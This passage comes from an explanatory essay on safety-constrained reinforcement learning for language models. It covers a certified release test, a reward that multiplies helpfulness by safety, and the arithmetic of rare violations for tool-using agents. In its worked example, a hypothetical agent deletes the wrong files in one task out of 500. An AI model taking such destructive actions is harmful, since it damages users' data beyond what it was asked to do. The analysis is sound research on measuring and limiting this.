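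K depends on the chosen confidence level, the training batch size and the number of prompts reserved for a later test. If the developer wants 90% confidence, trains on batches of 64 and reserves 4,000 prompts, K is about 0.69 with the constants that Chittepu and colleagues recommend. If costs have a standard deviation of 3 and the limit is zero, the average cost in training must then be about −2.1 or lower. Almost all of this margin comes from the small batches.

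The second precaution is a test on the reserved prompts. The algorithm calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost and releases the model only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". In the example, the test's allowance for error is only 0.06. A model with a measured average of −0.10 would pass, and one with −0.03 would fail.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that, at this confidence level, the algorithm has at most a 10% chance of returning a model above the limit. They assume that users' prompts resemble the test prompts and that the average over the test prompts is normally distributed, which is reasonable for a large sample. People who search for jailbreaks would violate the first assumption.

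In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every candidate passed the test and none exceeded the limit on a large separate set of prompts. If the true failure rate were 10%, all 30 trials would still succeed about 4% of the time. A second experiment compared this stricter method with Safe RLHF at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, training once at each limit. Both methods met the first three limits, but only the stricter method met −9 and −12.

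GPT-4 also preferred the new method's answers more often in a comparison on 100 prompts, both for helpfulness (55 wins, 30 losses) and for harmlessness (46 wins, 29 losses). The helpfulness result is surprising because tightening a limit cannot raise the best achievable reward. Safe RLHF's training probably stopped short of the trade-off frontier, so the result does not show that a stricter limit makes models more helpful.

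The guarantee has a larger gap because Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses to set the zero point. They can therefore certify that the average score is below zero without knowing what share of answers people would call harmful. Applying the same test to calibrated scores, or directly to human labels, would give a more useful guarantee.

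The same test works after training with a fixed weight or a barrier, but trying many coefficients weakens the guarantee. If ten models all slightly exceed the limit and each has a 10% chance of passing an independent test, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. A developer who tries many coefficients would need a stricter test for each model or a fresh set of prompts for the one finally chosen.

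### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

At least one large developer has published a reward that uses neither a multiplier nor a weighted sum. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes safety training that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier OpenAI models learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. The newer training is based on the answer instead, so a model can give general information on a sensitive subject and omit the details that would make it dangerous.

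One reward model scores helpfulness h from 0 to 1, and another scores compliance with the safety policy s from 0 to 1. The final reward is

h × s

An answer can count as helpful if it does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal and offers safe alternatives. An answer with a severe violation has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is.

Suppose a user asks a question with both legitimate and dangerous uses, and three possible answers score as follows. The last two columns show a weighted sum, helpfulness minus w(1 − s).

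| Answer | h | s | h × s | Weighted sum, w = 0.25 | Weighted sum, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The product selects the general guidance without needing a weight, whereas the weighted sum selects it only if w is above 0.375. Under the product, a small gain in safety raises the reward by h times the gain, so the trade-off rate changes from answer to answer. An extra 0.1 of safety adds 0.09 to the reward for the full instructions but only 0.01 for the bare refusal.

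Doubling every helpfulness score doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged, so the method avoids the scale problem of a weighted sum. But it needs a meaningful zero for helpfulness. Adding 1 to each h would give products of 0.38, 1.6 and 1.1, and the bare refusal would rank above the full instructions instead of below them.

The product also does not limit how often violations occur. A model that always gets h = 1 but commits a severe violation in one answer out of ten would have an average reward of 0.9. A model that never commits violations and always gets h = 0.8 would average 0.8, so training would favor the first model, even though a 5% limit on violations would rule it out.

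Yuan and colleagues tested the approach by comparing two models that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, the model with the new training was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. But the baseline was trained to refuse, and the two models also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore supports judging answers instead of requests, but does not show whether a product of scores works better than a learned multiplier or a penalty.

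Public descriptions of other systems can be unclear about the method. Dai and colleagues say that the developers of Meta's Llama 2 had to adjust the weights between rewards and costs by hand, while Chittepu and colleagues list it among models that use a safety model as a constraint. A published formula for one model also does not show how its developer trained later ones.

### Agents that use tools

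In all of these experiments, the cost model or judge scores one answer to one prompt. Dai and colleagues mention multi-turn conversations as a possible extension. An agent that uses software tools may take hundreds of steps, and a harmful action may be rare and come near the end. None of the experiments above compares a learned multiplier with a tuned fixed penalty for training such an agent, so that comparison can only be based on theory and arithmetic.

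Suppose an agent deletes the wrong files in one task out of 500, and the developer wants at most one in 1,000. About 60% of batches of 256 tasks contain no such deletion. The developer needs about 8,000 tasks to confirm by two standard errors that the rate is above the limit.

When costs are rare, a rectified penalty behaves much like a weighted sum. A single deletion in a batch gives a measured rate of 0.0039, almost four times the limit, which triggers the penalty. The penalty therefore applies to nearly every deletion, even if the agent's true rate is well below the limit, and the exact-penalty property no longer holds.

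A learned multiplier λ handles this better because it adds up evidence from many batches. With a dual step size of 1, a batch with one deletion raises λ by 0.0029 and a clean batch lowers it by 0.001. These changes cancel when about one batch in four contains a deletion, which is the rate the limit allows. However, λ responds slowly, needing about 1,000 batches to rise by 1 when deletions occur at twice the permitted rate. A larger step size would speed this up but make λ jump after every deletion.

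The policy update also receives little signal about deletions. If GRPO compares 16 attempts at each task, about 97% of the groups contain no deletion and give no information about how to avoid one.

Discounting the safety cost causes a separate problem when violations happen late in a task. With a discount factor of 0.99, a deletion at the 200th step counts as only 0.135 of a deletion. A limit of 0.001 on the discounted cost would then allow a deletion at that step in about one in 135 tasks, more than seven times the intended rate. The developer can avoid this by leaving the safety cost undiscounted.

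Training on tasks where violations are more common would help when violations are rare. *Safety as a Budget* starts from 598 harmful requests, keeps the 130 for which the model's four sampled answers included both harmful and harmless ones, and trains on 120 of those. Developers could choose an agent's tasks in the same way, so that more groups of attempts include both safe and unsafe ones. The limit would then apply to the violation rate on these difficult tasks, so developers would still have to measure the rate in ordinary use separately.
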